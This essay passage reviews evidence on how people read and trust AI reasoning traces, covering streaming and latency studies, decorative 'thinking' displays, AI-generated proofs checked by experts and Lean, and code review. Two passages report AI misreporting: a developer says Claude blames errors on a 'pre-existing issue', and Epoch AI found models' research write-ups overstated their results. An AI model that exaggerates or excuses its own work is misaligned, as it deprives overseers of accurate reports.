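Companies have made only vague statements about how many people look at the reasoning. bcherny wrote that Claude Code hides it "since most people don't look at it", and that leaving out the summaries also makes responses faster. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, a Google employee called the share of people who do or will read the thoughts in the Gemini app "very small". Both writers were defending a decision to show less, but their statements fit what most participants told Pang and colleagues about their own habits.

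Users might open the reasoning panel only when an answer looks wrong, so low readership wouldn't show that the reasoning is useless. Even a complete record of clicks would be easy to misread for the same reason. Suppose a user gets 100 answers and opens the panel for the 5 that look suspicious. Of those 5, 2 are wrong, and of the other 95, 5 are wrong. The error rate would be 40 percent with the panel open and about 5 percent with it closed, even if reading the panel helped the user catch both errors. The same problem affects any comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes in ordinary use, because people tend to save the thinking mode for hard questions.

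Developers who read the reasoning mostly describe using it to steer the model. When Google replaced raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, its site for developers, one developer complained in *Massive Regression* that the traces had been "incredibly helpful for debugging where the model was going wrong". In replies to bcherny, one developer describes stopping Claude when its thinking heads in the wrong direction, and another often notices while reading that the original request left out an instruction.

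In both cases the developer already knows what they wanted and compares the trace with that. This takes much less effort than checking whether a proof is valid, and it works even if the trace doesn't faithfully record what drives the model, provided that a misunderstanding of the task shows up in the text. Google conceded in *Massive Regression* that its summaries lacked the depth for this, "especially for debugging prompts and validating Gemini's assumptions".

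The developers also disagreed about how much the thinking text reveals. One had often seen Claude write confused nonsense in its thinking and then do the right thing. Another had set up a program that interrupts Claude when certain phrases appear in its thinking, including "pre-existing issue", which this developer said Claude uses to excuse its own errors. A third replied that some issues in their projects really had been there before and that Claude had identified them correctly, so an alarm based on that phrase would have stopped good work. These anecdotes come from people who cared enough about a lost feature to complain, so they show possible uses of a trace but not how often it helps.

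### The same text, delivered in two ways

Data from products can also show what makes an answer seem reliable. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send one question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by reusing a stored answer when someone had already asked the same model the same question. In those cases, visitors were randomly given either the stored answer or a new one.

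New answers were *streamed*, meaning they appeared gradually as the model wrote them. The site was supposed to imitate this for stored answers by adding pauses, but a bug cut the pauses short, creating an accidental experiment on how answers are delivered. The typical stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new answer took 4.3 seconds.

When a stored answer competed with a new one and the voter picked a winner, the stored answer won only 22 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question and estimate that instant delivery lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. The 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57 percent of their votes when streamed and 29 percent when they appeared all at once.

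Voters could also label their choices. When an answer appeared instantly instead of being streamed, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The text was identical, so its content can't explain these differences. A stored answer can go out of date, for instance if someone asks for today's date, but excluding such questions reduced the overall penalty only slightly, to about 25 points.

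Part of the effect comes from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing. When both answers were stored, each still got fewer thumbs-up than a new answer, but the drop was about half as large as when a stored answer sat beside a new one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people either give credit for the effort they seem to see or find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also can't show that voters believed the instant answers contained errors, since people may have picked a label to justify a preference they already had.

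The kinds of questions asked also limit the result. A visitor could get a stored answer only if someone had recently asked the same question, so many of the questions were short and common, such as the capital of France. The ten most frequent accounted for 62 percent of the answers in the test. People might be less influenced by how an answer is delivered when they have a difficult question of their own. However, the penalty was at least as large for long answers.

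The experiment varied only how answers were delivered. compar:IA shows the reasoning text of reasoning models in a panel above the answer, but it did so for both stored and new answers. The result shows how easily a user's sense that an answer is right can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. A product that streams its reasoning to the screen might gain credibility in the same way, regardless of what the reasoning contains.

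### What waiting does

Reasoning models are slow, and people could take the delay as a sign of care. Simply comparing fast and slow answers can't test this, because harder questions take longer. Chen and colleagues therefore used delays caused by congestion. On days when a model was answering other visitors unusually slowly, a given visitor also waited longer, for reasons unrelated to the question.

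In 324,029 compar:IA conversations where both answers were streamed, slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. The estimated effect of doubling the time ranges from a 5.4-point decrease in the chance of winning to a 1.4-point increase, which rules out a large benefit. Normally, 23 percent of visitors asked a second question, but each doubling of the wait reduced this by about 1.3 points. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

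Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users were less likely to send another message after a reply that congestion had slowed. This effect was clear only for the older GPT-3.5 models and for replies later in a conversation. They found no clear effect for the group that included GPT-4 models and o1, so the result may not carry over to people who have deliberately chosen a reasoning model. Fewer follow-up questions are a sign of lower engagement, but they don't show that people checked less or ended up with worse answers, since a user may also stop asking because the answer was good enough.

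A laboratory experiment found that a different kind of delay can help. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode. The first word of each response appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. Afterwards, people rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7:

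| Rating | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Useful | 6.19 | 6.44 | no clear difference from either |

The delay had no clear effect on trust or on how often people sent prompts or copied text. Of the 140 people who said they noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and about one in seven suspected a technical problem.

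The result for thoughtfulness is fairly strong, but the one for usefulness is less so. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings of quality. If delay had no effect on any of them and the ratings were independent, the chance that at least one would look as convincing as the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would be

1 − (1 − 0.028)⁷ ≈ 0.18

The two studies changed different parts of the wait, so their results don't conflict. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word, while congestion lengthened the total time until the last word. A reasoning model pauses mostly before the first word of its answer, which is closer to the delay Tan and colleagues tested in the laboratory. Its answers may therefore seem more thoughtful even when the thinking didn't change them. But a 20-second delay had no more effect than a 9-second one, and reasoning models often take longer than 20 seconds.

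### A display of thinking without any reasoning

Products can fill the pause before an answer with text. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how this text affects people's impressions when it plays no part in producing the answer. In the study, 234 people described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and a chatbot replied with a short suggestion. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the suggestion.

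GPT-4o wrote the text in the panel. Its instructions were to write one or two sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, and not to describe the reply itself. One version stressed empathy and the other expertise. The prompt for the suggestion was the same in every group.

People who saw the empathetic text rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01 in the group without a panel. People who saw the expert text gave it 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7. One participant in the expert group said the display had confirmed that the advice rested on what the chatbot considered reliable sources. The chatbot hadn't consulted any sources, and the display included that statement only because the researchers had asked for one of that kind.

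The trust result needs some caution because only one of the four questions behind it asked about trust. The other three asked whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs or intentions. The group without a panel also seems to have had no five-second pause, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a pause can improve impressions by itself. The effect of the wording is clearest between the two groups that saw a panel. Those who saw the empathetic text rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness about 10 points higher out of 100 than those who saw the expert text.

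None of the personal problems had a known right answer, so Cox and colleagues couldn't test whether the display made people accept bad advice. But the display contained nothing to help people tell good advice from bad, so any extra willingness to follow the advice would apply to both. Fernandes and colleagues likewise found that summaries of real reasoning raised trust without improving scores.

### What mathematicians check

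Experts have much better tools for checking an answer than an app's users do. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought an algorithm with both properties for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

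Unless the three had special access to Astra's raw traces, they must have worked from the model's answers, perhaps with summaries. Other readers then got a version that had been rewritten further. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did similar work on *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, an October 2026 result about two standard problems in computer science. They simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

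Computers can also check proofs. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI published both versions on October 26, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

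Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Readers don't have to judge whether the argument sounds convincing, and how the model found it doesn't matter. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. If someone entered the bat-and-ball puzzle with "the bat costs $1.00" in place of "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball", Lean would correctly accept a proof that the ball costs 10 cents. For a research conjecture, the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them takes much less work than checking everything.

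These cases support the idea that people can rely on AI reasoning without seeing the trace, as long as they get an argument that someone or something can check. Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrites a finished solution for a small verifier, works on the same principle. The cases don't show how often models' proofs turn out to be correct. Suppose models write convincing proofs for 40 open problems and 10 of them are right. If researchers publish only those 10, every AI proof the public hears about is valid, but a mathematician who receives one of the 40 has a 25 percent chance of having a correct one.

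The reviewers also had more expertise than most users. A specialist in algorithms can notice a missing step and often fill it in, while the ordinary readers Park and colleagues tested mostly overlooked such gaps. Most users also ask questions that nobody will write a formal proof for, such as which of two job offers to take.

### Research reports and code

Research results are harder to check than proofs, because a report can be clear and consistent while misdescribing what happened in the experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these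 results.

Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had an independent standard for comparison. Someone with only the write-up would have had to rerun the experiments or check the data, and a longer explanation by the same model might have repeated the exaggeration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, and those researchers judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. These are only a few projects, but they help balance a public record in which successful proofs get far more attention than failed attempts.

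Code falls between the two. A reviewer can run it and test it, but tests rarely cover everything that can go wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This is encouraging, since it comes from real work and a large group. But even if the share of changes reversed stays the same, developers who make more changes will have more reversals. If the company reversed 2 percent of changes, a developer who went from 100 changes to 200 would go from 2 reversals to 4. The measure also includes only problems that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change, so it could miss a subtle security flaw that stays in the code for years. And developers with a target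 to meet may have split their work into smaller changes, which are easier to review and less likely to cause trouble.

The study doesn't separate the effect of visible reasoning from the effects of the code, the tests and the developers' own experience. A developer who replied to bcherny argued that reviewers don't need the reasoning, because the code is a better guide to what a model is doing. The code is a better guide to what happens when it runs, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code why the model chose one design over another or what it assumed about a request.

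Other evidence suggests that when AI increases output, finished work doesn't increase as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to an MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Possible reasons include slow review, testing, planning and limited demand for new software. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25 percent who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.
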